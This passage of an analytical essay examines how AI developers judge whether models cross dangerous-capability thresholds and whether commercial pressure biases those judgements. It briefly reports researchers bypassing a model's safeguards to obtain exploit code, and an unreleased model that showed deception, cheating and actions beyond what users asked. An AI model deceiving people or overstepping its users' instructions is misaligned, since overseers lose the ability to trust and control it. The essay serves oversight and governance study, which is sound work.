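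The final step is approval, which at Anthropic requires the signatures of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. For the company's periodic Risk Reports, internal experts write a draft and colleagues criticise it before the two decide whether it is adequate. The board and the oversight trust normally see the report only after that decision. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted version, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. These measures should make a plainly unreasonable finding hard to hide, but they help less with a borderline finding that most colleagues would regard as fair.

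### How the three frameworks compare

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework involve the same six choices. The table shows how each company has handled them, with the framework edition in brackets.

| Choice | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threat | Novices making known weapons; well-resourced teams making new ones | Novices making known weapons; experts making new ones, or a model doing the work by itself | People with low to medium resources causing severe harm |
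| Tests | Chosen for each model | Automated tests, then deeper studies | "Early warning" tests, then a closer assessment |
| Elicitation | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk | One round counts as a lower bound | Adds tools and other aids that later systems may have |
| Score named in advance | None | Scores that prompt a closer look | "Alert thresholds" that prompt a closer look |
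| Expert opinion | Experts inside and outside the company | Part of the deeper studies | Experts inside and outside, as needed |
| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

The companies differ most in whether they name a score in advance. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set scores that work as alarms. When a model reaches one, the company examines the model more closely before deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. If the company decides it hasn't, it has to explain why the model is still some distance short of the threshold. Anthropic has not committed to doing this at any particular score. Naming a score in advance has only a limited advantage, because the company chooses the score and can set it too high or replace the test.

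The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI counted the help a novice gets beyond the tools available in 2021. For CB-2, Anthropic compares its model with the best models of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give would count under OpenAI's approach but not under Anthropic's. An easily missed phrase about the baseline can thus change a finding even when the test results stay the same. These baselines belong to different thresholds, so they don't show that either company is stricter overall.

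All three companies consult outsiders at some stage, but none lets them make the determination.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and new kinds of weapon

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and found that it doesn't cross CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos and Fable share an underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos.

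Anthropic had made several similar findings in the previous few months. In June it placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they had access to it without safeguards. In September it listed the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold: few original ideas, poor strategic and technical judgement, and mistakes that only someone with significant expertise would catch. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no improvement on several of the weaknesses that the company had considered "disqualifying" in Mythos 5.1.

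The main published evidence for Mythos 5.2 comes from an exercise in which people had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card.

Graders estimated that reproducing the Mythos 5.2 submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which had come out only seven weeks earlier. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, so by that estimate they worked about 7.5 times as fast with Mythos 5.2. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 is about 4, if those teams had the same amount of time. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

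The plans were less impressive. None has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated one came from a team of bacteriophage experts, which suggests that human expertise still made a difference. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as when the model cited papers with only a shallow connection to the problem or overstated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing literature and computational analysis, but poor at telling which ideas are new and which technical details matter.

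For CB-2, the feasibility scores are more relevant than the time saved, because a team that works seven times faster with a model may still need a specialist. But the participants' answers are weak evidence. People who have just finished a task with a tool can only guess how they would have managed without it, and a tight deadline makes it easy to answer "impossible".

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed CB-2. But he says "we need clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". A reader of the results can't tell whether a feasibility score of 5 or 8 out of 10 would have been enough, or whether saving 30 working days would have mattered. He also doubts that this method will reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happens. Each model is a little better than the last, and each time the company can truthfully report a modest improvement.

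The list of disqualifying weaknesses is a partial answer to him, because it implies that a model without them might cross the threshold. But Anthropic attached no score to any of them, and it can add another after testing the next model. It is also unclear how serious a weakness must be to disqualify a model. Human experts also sometimes overestimate how new their ideas are, and the threshold concerns what a capable team can do with the model, including catching some of its mistakes. Anthropic's best reply is that catching some of these mistakes takes significant expertise, which the team is supposed to lack.

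The earlier crop exercise with Mythos 5.1 shows how much room this leaves for judgment. Five teams each had to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had biologists from more general backgrounds. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

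This result could support an argument that Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-2, since the threshold is about replacing scarce expertise. I think Anthropic's reading is better, because these specialists weren't among the world's few best, the plans stayed on paper, and five teams is a very small sample. Still, the company had to weigh a result that looked like substitution against expert reviews that didn't, and its policy had no rule for how much weight to give each.

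There are two reasons to doubt that this was shading. Anthropic published the crop result although it was inconvenient, and the company had little to gain by avoiding CB-2. Under its policy, a model that crosses the threshold must have protections at least as strong as the existing ones for a wider range of biological uses, and Anthropic must identify the most worrying threats and advise governments on them. It had already extended its biological safeguards for Mythos 5, and it did the same for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* similarly notes that, with Mythos 5, Anthropic was already taking protective measures in a grey area below CB-2.

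METR (2026), which tests AI models, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. It had access to an early version of the model and some information from Anthropic, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. No comparable outside check of the biological finding is public. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 were highly concerned that no third party had assessed its biological abilities or verified the claims about CB-2, although outsiders had examined it in other areas.

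### Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it reported that it hadn't fully followed that version on several occasions. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or having it try several times and keeping the best attempt. Leaving these out tends to make a model look weaker. Anthropic had disclosed these gaps in its internal report at the time and thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

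Anthropic had also completed its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. This small breach may have made the findings more reliable, because Anthropic used the extra time to improve its elicitation. A strict deadline can lead to poor testing when staff have to choose between finishing on time and finding out what the model can do.

The scaling buffer had a more fundamental problem. The old policy called for a safety margin large enough that a model that passed its tests would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as well as extra hardware. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish this margin. It relied on rough predictions instead, because its techniques couldn't produce confident ones.

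The remaining lapse concerned tests of whether a model could work autonomously. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks named in its policy with ones it thought were better, and on one reading it should have updated the policy too.

Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and better tracking. The new version allowed six months between rounds of testing. It also dropped the sixfold margin and a rule that had set aside 1 percent of computing power for elicitation. In their place, Anthropic promised to match the effort it expected from potential attackers and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results.

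Matching an attacker's effort is a more sensible aim than spending a fixed percentage, which could be far too much or too little. But outsiders learned about these lapses only because the old rules were specific enough for Anthropic to notice that it had broken them. It would be much harder to catch the company making too little effort to imitate an attacker.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

The flexible approach soon ran into the "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where models pass the quick tests but the company still can't show whether the risk is low or high.

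Quick tests are useful mainly while models fail them. If a model can't answer basic questions about virology, it is unlikely to be able to guide someone through making a virus. Once it can answer them, its score no longer distinguishes a model that is good at exams from one that would be useful to an attacker. The developer then needs harder tests, and the most convincing involve people doing real laboratory work.

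Anthropic's laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because newer models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months, so a six-month trial of the first would have ended after the third was already in use. This delay weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If a trial shows that a model gives dangerous help, its more capable successors probably do too, but a trial that finds little or no help is only weak evidence about a successor that didn't exist when the trial began.

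According to Anthropic, its uncertainty about whether its model had crossed a threshold also made it harder to persuade others to act. The company had hoped that a crossing would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors, but an uncertain result is a weak argument for costly measures across a whole industry.

A policy can deal with ambiguity by stating what happens when nobody can prove whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had crossed unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. In the toy model's terms, this made a vague result unfavourable by default, which removed much of the benefit of leaving results vague.

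Anthropic still treats its models this way for CB-1, where it admits that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether they cross. For CB-2 it makes a definite finding that they don't, even though the judgement became much less clear with Mythos 5. The two approaches aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the evidence for CB-2 may really be stronger. But a reader has to take the company's word for where "unclear" ends and "not crossed" begins. (Anthropic has also reworded CB-2 itself, most recently in May 2026.)

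### Why a bank has less room

A bank's accountants make judgements too, especially about which loans will go bad, but rules limit the effect of those judgements. For example, only part of a large loan-loss allowance counts as capital, and a long-overdue unsecured loan gets a higher risk weight however optimistic the bank is about the borrower. No such rule sets how many expert ratings an AI developer needs for a valid sample, or what feasibility score counts as success.

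Other people also check the bank's work. Auditors propose corrections, as IndyMac's did, and an examiner can recalculate the ratio from the same loan files the bank used. Anthropic plans to have a third party review its compliance about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a finding without judging whether it was correct.

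The bank's checks aren't foolproof. IndyMac's auditors relented once the regulator had approved the backdating, and banks that used their own risk models tended to underestimate defaults. Researchers could expose that bias because loans eventually default or don't. A finding about biological weapons may never be tested that way. If nobody uses a model to make a new weapon, the reason could be that the model couldn't help, the safeguards worked, or nobody tried.

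A developer could get something closer to loan data by keeping its old models and retesting them. For example, an independent team might re-examine Mythos 5.1 in 2027 with better tools and a larger budget. If it found much more ability than Anthropic did, the original testing was too weak. One such result could be an honest mistake, but the same result for many models would show that the company tends to underestimate them. Showing that anyone did so on purpose would take more evidence.

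### Telling uncertainty from shading

A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold and one that would rather not know may both write in a system card that the evidence falls short. Readers therefore can't easily tell from the published finding whether the company was honestly uncertain or shaded its conclusion.

It would help most to know what the company expected to conclude before it saw the results. The testers could write down beforehand which scores would lead them to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, and give a sealed copy to someone outside the company. They could still depart from this plan if the tests turned out to be flawed, but they would have to explain why. This also answers part of Anthropic's objection to fixed tests, because the company could write a new plan for each model.

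An outsider would also need the company's internal comments and the results left out of the summary, such as individual expert ratings, scores from earlier versions of the model and any tests the company dropped. If the comments showed that the biologists thought a model had crossed the threshold and a senior executive overruled them shortly before launch, that would look rather like the thrift cases in which staff applied the rule and their superiors gave way. If they showed that the biologists were divided from the start, the uncertainty was probably real.

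Better still, an outside assessor could judge the same evidence. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want a report for each major model like the one that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote on a recent Anthropic Risk Report. The assessor would see all the non-public data behind the finding and get answers to follow-up questions. The reviewers and Mowshowitz both agreed with Anthropic about CB-2, but they relied on the evidence Anthropic had chosen to publish.

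If an independent panel re-examined enough borderline findings, the direction of its disagreements with the companies would be informative. Suppose it disagreed with them on 20 findings. If the companies had been uncertain but fair, they should have placed the model too low in about half of these cases and too high in the other half. The chance of 15 or more being too low would then be only about 2 percent. A company that really leans towards caution should err on the high side more often than the low side.

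The industry has far fewer cases than that. Even if a company had placed the model too low in all four of four disagreements, the chance of that happening without bias would be 1 in 16. The true chance would be higher, because successive models from one company have similar strengths and weaknesses, and the same people usually judge them. For now, it may be more revealing to compare how a company resolves similar doubts when crossing a threshold would place a light burden on it and when the burden would be heavy.

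## What crossing a threshold costs a developer, and when developers have acted early

The toy model predicts little shading when crossing a threshold places a small burden on the developer, and a lot when the burden is large. So far, crossing has taken staff time and computing power, annoyed some customers and caused a few weeks of delay. AI developers have several times accepted such burdens while unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. The thresholds that could impose much larger burdens have hardly been tested.

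### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic made its first upgrade in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company sorted possible uses of its models into prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible, and generated examples of each. It used these examples to train classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. The classifiers blocked a narrow range of help with biological weapons.

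Anthropic also had to make it harder for anyone to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It limited how fast data could leave its systems, controlled what software could run on staff computers, and required two people to authorise some actions.

Much of this is a one-off expense, but the classifiers use computing power for as long as the model is in service. Anthropic expected that overhead to be "moderate" and wrongly blocked requests to affect only a small part of its traffic. Looking back in February 2026, it called the cost of the whole upgrade reasonable. These are Anthropic's own descriptions, given without monetary figures, but its conduct supports them. It had reserved the right to switch ASL-3 off if Opus 4 did not need it, and nine months later it was still improving the safeguards.

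Later safeguards were harder on customers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers that passed most questions about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to an older and weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but a biologist could encounter it throughout the day. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

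Anthropic blocked so much because more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5's general release by weeks or months, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An August update cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. A company in a hurry can therefore launch sooner with crude safeguards, which shifts much of the burden from its schedule to one group of customers.

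OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for a "Critical" model even while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company therefore can't put off the expense by keeping the model in-house.

The first model to reach that tier was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors everything the model does with software tools for outside users, at "significant compute cost". OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The release came 27 days after OpenAI first said that it couldn't rule out Critical capability, so that finding can't have delayed the launch by more than 27 days.

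Even a delay of a few weeks matters when a rival isn't delayed too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days after Anthropic insisted it didn't need to slow down, OpenAI paused some of its work. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the strongest measures in its old policy might prove "outright impossible" without collective action. It cited, as an example, a report on protecting model weights by RAND, a US research organisation. RAND's top security level, SL5, is meant to stop priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. RAND found SL5 "currently not possible" and thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

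If a company can't build the required safeguards at any price, crossing the threshold means stopping. In the toy model, *C* is then the value of the whole product line for as long as the stop lasts. Before any of its models reached the relevant thresholds, Anthropic gave up the commitments that would have put it in this position, so nobody got to see how it would have judged a borderline model with that much at stake.

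### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model before it had results showing whether that model would need them. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was comfortably below the relevant threshold, which concerned significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with a basic technical education. But it had improved on some of the stand-in tasks for biological weapons, and Anthropic expected a successor to come close to the threshold. The company wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start finding their flaws.

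Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers said it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, but it applied them because it could no longer rule out the need. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, had improved less, and Anthropic kept it under the older protections.

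Anthropic was following its own rule, which at the time counted an unclear result as a crossing, but somebody still had to admit that the result was unclear. They could have argued instead that stand-in tasks prove little about real weapons, which is true and which Anthropic itself says in other contexts.

Anthropic also determined that Opus 4 didn't need the next level up, ASL-4, whose safeguards it had largely left undefined. So in the same month, for the same model, it left the question open at the threshold where it had safeguards ready and firmly ruled out the threshold where it didn't. A good innocent explanation is that the higher threshold was further away and therefore easier to rule out. But a company that biased its finding to avoid the expense of the higher threshold would have reported the same two results.

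### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to treat it as High capability in biology and chemistry.

The test results were mixed. On questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, the model scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On a test of obscure practical knowledge, it scored above 63 percent, the 80th percentile among experts, but below the 80 percent that experts reached by consensus. On virology problems, it did no better than its predecessors.

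The clearest gain was in finding and combining published research. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the model ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Seven experts who each spent several hours with the model thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but they also found errors that could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

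OpenAI acted because of the trend across its models. Earlier ones were already "on the cusp" of High, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold even if no single one looked important. This reasoning addresses a problem Mowshowitz later raised about Anthropic's findings, where each model is only a little better than the last. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post quoted by Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he couldn't be sure it would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm.

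*ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis on the AI Lab Watch blog, notes that the model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. Yet BGR had reported in June that OpenAI still considered o3 below High. The ability to browse explains some of the difference in classification, but the state of the safeguards may also explain some of it. According to OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute had been trying to break the company's biological safeguards since May. In June, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*).

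By July, OpenAI could classify a model as High and release it the same day because the safeguards were ready, which is how a threshold is supposed to work. But this doesn't show whether OpenAI would have reached the same finding if the safeguards had been unfinished and the finding would have delayed a launch.

### Cybersecurity and biology in 2026

OpenAI also did some preparation before its next early decision. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though new models could be High in cybersecurity. Two months later, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, though it disputed how much protection this required.

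In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It thought the model's hacking skills made a general release too dangerous without better safeguards. Anthropic gave up more this way than it would have by adding classifiers, and no capability threshold required it to. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outsider's summary of the company's policy, describes the decision as a separate judgement about cyber risk.

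Fable 5's biological safeguards in June also went beyond what Anthropic's formal finding required. Anthropic treated the underlying model as able to help with known weapons but judged it below CB-2, the threshold for help with new ones. It still blocked most biology questions, because it was "no longer certain" that its narrow block on weapons questions was enough. Part of the evidence was a test of predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. The model beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained it for this task. The skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

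Astra is the best evidence that a developer will disclose its doubts before it has a solution ready. OpenAI published its August doubts the day after it formed them, while it was still strengthening its security. Anthropic, with Opus 4, and OpenAI, with ChatGPT agent, each announced the doubt and the solution together.

The formal finding in September did fit the earlier pattern, because OpenAI announced it two days before the launch and declared its safeguards sufficient for release in the same document.

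### Why caution was affordable

Preparing early changes a developer's incentives as well as its safety. Suppose that building safeguards costs 10, running them costs 2, and delaying a launch until they are ready costs another 20. A developer that starts work only after a worrying test result faces *C* = 32. With *k* = 4, as in the earlier example, it will shade gaps up to √(64/4) = 4. A developer that has already built the safeguards can avoid only the running cost, so *C* = 2 and it will shade gaps only up to √(4/4) = 1.

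We can use the same invented numbers to work out when a false alarm is worth risking. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards would eventually cost the company 100, through lawsuits, lost customers and government action. The prepared developer does better by adding safeguards whenever it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2 percent, while the unprepared one does better only when it thinks the chance is above 32 percent. Both count only their own losses, and an attack with a biological weapon would do far more harm to everyone else, so even the prepared developer may be less careful than the public would like.

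A false alarm over Opus 4 would have wasted some computing power and led the model to refuse some harmless questions, and Anthropic could have reversed the decision later. A public failure is harder to reverse, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government placed export controls on it. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, it shut the model off for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because every weaker model it tested could write the same code.

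The shutdown took a flagship product offline for 19 days over a bypass that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers nothing new. The classifiers had been diverting fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Even if every diverted session had been a complete loss, it would have taken more than 380 days of diversions to lose as many sessions as the shutdown did. The real figure is higher because diverted users got an answer from another good model.

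Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and the government acted anyway, so the episode doesn't show that safeguards protect a company from such losses. To get the model back online, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The shutdown suggests that, by mid-2026, a developer had good commercial reasons to accept some false alarms.

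Those reasons depend on somebody noticing the failure. A bypass that researchers can demonstrate is easy to notice, but if a model slightly speeds up a secret weapons programme, its developer may never hear about it or face any consequences.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. People expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

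Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the shelved model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what its users had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). These are failures of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably do what the people in charge of it wanted. They don't show that it had crossed a capability threshold, because a much weaker model could fail the same tests that a much stronger one passes.

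The case is still relevant to whether commercial pressure always decides the outcome. OpenAI had a nearly finished product, a launch planned for the following month and a rival that was still releasing models. It had set the standard itself, and "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a fairly narrow miss. A company determined to distort its results could have called a narrow miss a pass, or rerun the tests until it got one.

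But some things made the decision easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it wasn't short of new products. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier, and another model that ignored its instructions could have done the company serious damage. The loss was also temporary, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz's newsletter recorded.

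OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal reported it, so the decision is somewhat better evidence than an announcement the company planned for its own benefit. The late confirmation also suggests that developers may have dropped or delayed other models without outsiders knowing.

### The known findings

The table lists findings by Anthropic and OpenAI since the start of 2025. "Known weapons" covers CB-1 and the similar threshold that Anthropic applied to Opus 4, and "new weapons" means CB-2. "Unsure" marks cases where the company acted without a firm finding.

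| Date | Company | Model | Treated as crossed | Held below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | Known weapons |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Known weapons (unsure) | ASL-4 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | | Known weapons |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | | High, biology |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High, biology (unsure) | High, cyber |
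| Nov 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Known weapons (ASL-3 applied) | |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber (unsure) | |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Known weapons | New weapons; AI research |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | | AI research |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | Known weapons | New weapons; AI research |
| By Aug 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, cyber | Critical, cyber |
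| Aug–Sept 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber (unsure, then confirmed) | |
| Sept 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Known weapons | New weapons |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | | New weapons |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Company's finding on AI research | AI research | |

Google DeepMind's findings are missing from the table, so it can't show whether that company resolves its doubts in the same way.

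Most rows in the table are not very informative. Once Anthropic had put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and built the classifiers, treating a later and stronger model the same way was almost automatic. The first crossings are more informative because the company had to take on a new burden. The table has only five, and in four of them the company acted while still unsure.

The burden of crossing a threshold explains some of this pattern but not all. Treating Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent as over the threshold added little burden because the safeguards were ready. The burden was large for Astra, but OpenAI still acted early. Anthropic has judged its models to be below the new-weapons threshold, but it had little to gain from those findings.

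With data on thousands of banks, researchers could test whether too many had capital just above a cutoff. Fifteen rows are too few for that kind of test. The test also requires each case's distance from the threshold, and AI developers generally publish only which side a model is on. The rows also involve several thresholds with no common scale, so biology and cybersecurity findings can't go into the same histogram.

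More releases would add only limited evidence, because successive models from one company aren't independent cases. The table would also miss some of the most useful cases. If a developer weakens a model's biology training to keep it below a threshold, or abandons a model before making a finding, the table would show at most "held below". By contrast, when a bank shrinks to avoid a rule, its quarterly reports record the change.

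## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a rare case in which outsiders have read a developer's private reasoning and compared it with the published finding. Anthropic set the threshold out of concern that if each model speeds up development of the next, other dangerous abilities may also arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. The company placed itself below the threshold from February to August 2026 and above it in November. By the summer, its estimates were so close to the threshold that whether it had crossed depended on choices such as which years it used for comparison.

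### Sixteen members of staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, version 2.2 of its policy was still in force. That version had two thresholds for AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It crossed the higher one if it could cause a dramatic acceleration, which a footnote explained as two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024.

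Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case showing that it had identified the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. Crossing the higher one would also have required security good enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing the model, a much heavier burden.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was below the lower threshold but said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that they were no longer very informative, so Anthropic based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, to avoid a difficult judgment about where an unclear threshold lay.

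METR reviewed the version of the argument in Anthropic's February Risk Report, where Anthropic considered whether the model could automate research in any important field. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Even a unanimous "no" from 16 people chosen at random would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues thinking "yes". METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

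METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that weren't in the report. Its own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make and still found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion.

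So the first outside check found that the conclusion was sound but the argument for it was weak. That isn't obviously shading, but relying on weak evidence could also lead a company to a wrong conclusion, and the surveys soon became harder to interpret. In the spring, staff using Claude Mythos Preview reported that it made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined what that could mean in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, the figure means that Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all its AI tools but its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

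### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

METR also objected to the February argument because AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A threshold based on replacing researchers could miss that speedup. Anthropic reworded the threshold in version 3.1 of its policy and again in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and defines the threshold by the speed of progress.

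Version 3.4 sets two conditions, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in AI capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the doubling must be plausibly attributable to AI doing that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic or see the parts that Anthropic removed.

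Crossing the threshold also had a lighter consequence, because version 3 of the policy had dropped the requirement to stop. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the new one an "early warning threshold".

Doubling the pace of progress is also much harder than doubling what a researcher gets done. Cotra explains why with a simple model. Capabilities improve because developers use more computing power to train models and because they find better methods, which let the same hardware go further. Suppose that computing power contributes growth at a rate *c* and better methods at a rate *m*, so that the total is *c* + *m*. If the total doubles while *c* stays the same, the new rate for methods, *m*′, has to satisfy

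*c* + *m*′ = 2(*c* + *m*), which gives *m*′ = 2*m* + *c*.

If *c* is between half of *m* and *m*, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That matches Cotra's estimate, which she widens to between two and three times to allow for uncertainty.

Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, so discoveries don't speed up in proportion to labour. If discoveries rise with the square root of labour, a two- to threefold speed-up in methods requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that the required speed-up in labour is roughly tenfold.

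Under the same model, a fourfold speed-up in labour would double *m* and make overall progress 1.5 to 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic would therefore have been below a threshold of 2 even if staff had been right about their own speed-up in the spring survey.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic placed its June and July models below the threshold. On 14 August, it then published its second *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July and lists the updated AI research threshold among the changes since February.

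The published finding was that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its production systems. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was less confident in that rating because its models had also reached the top of its best task-based tests.

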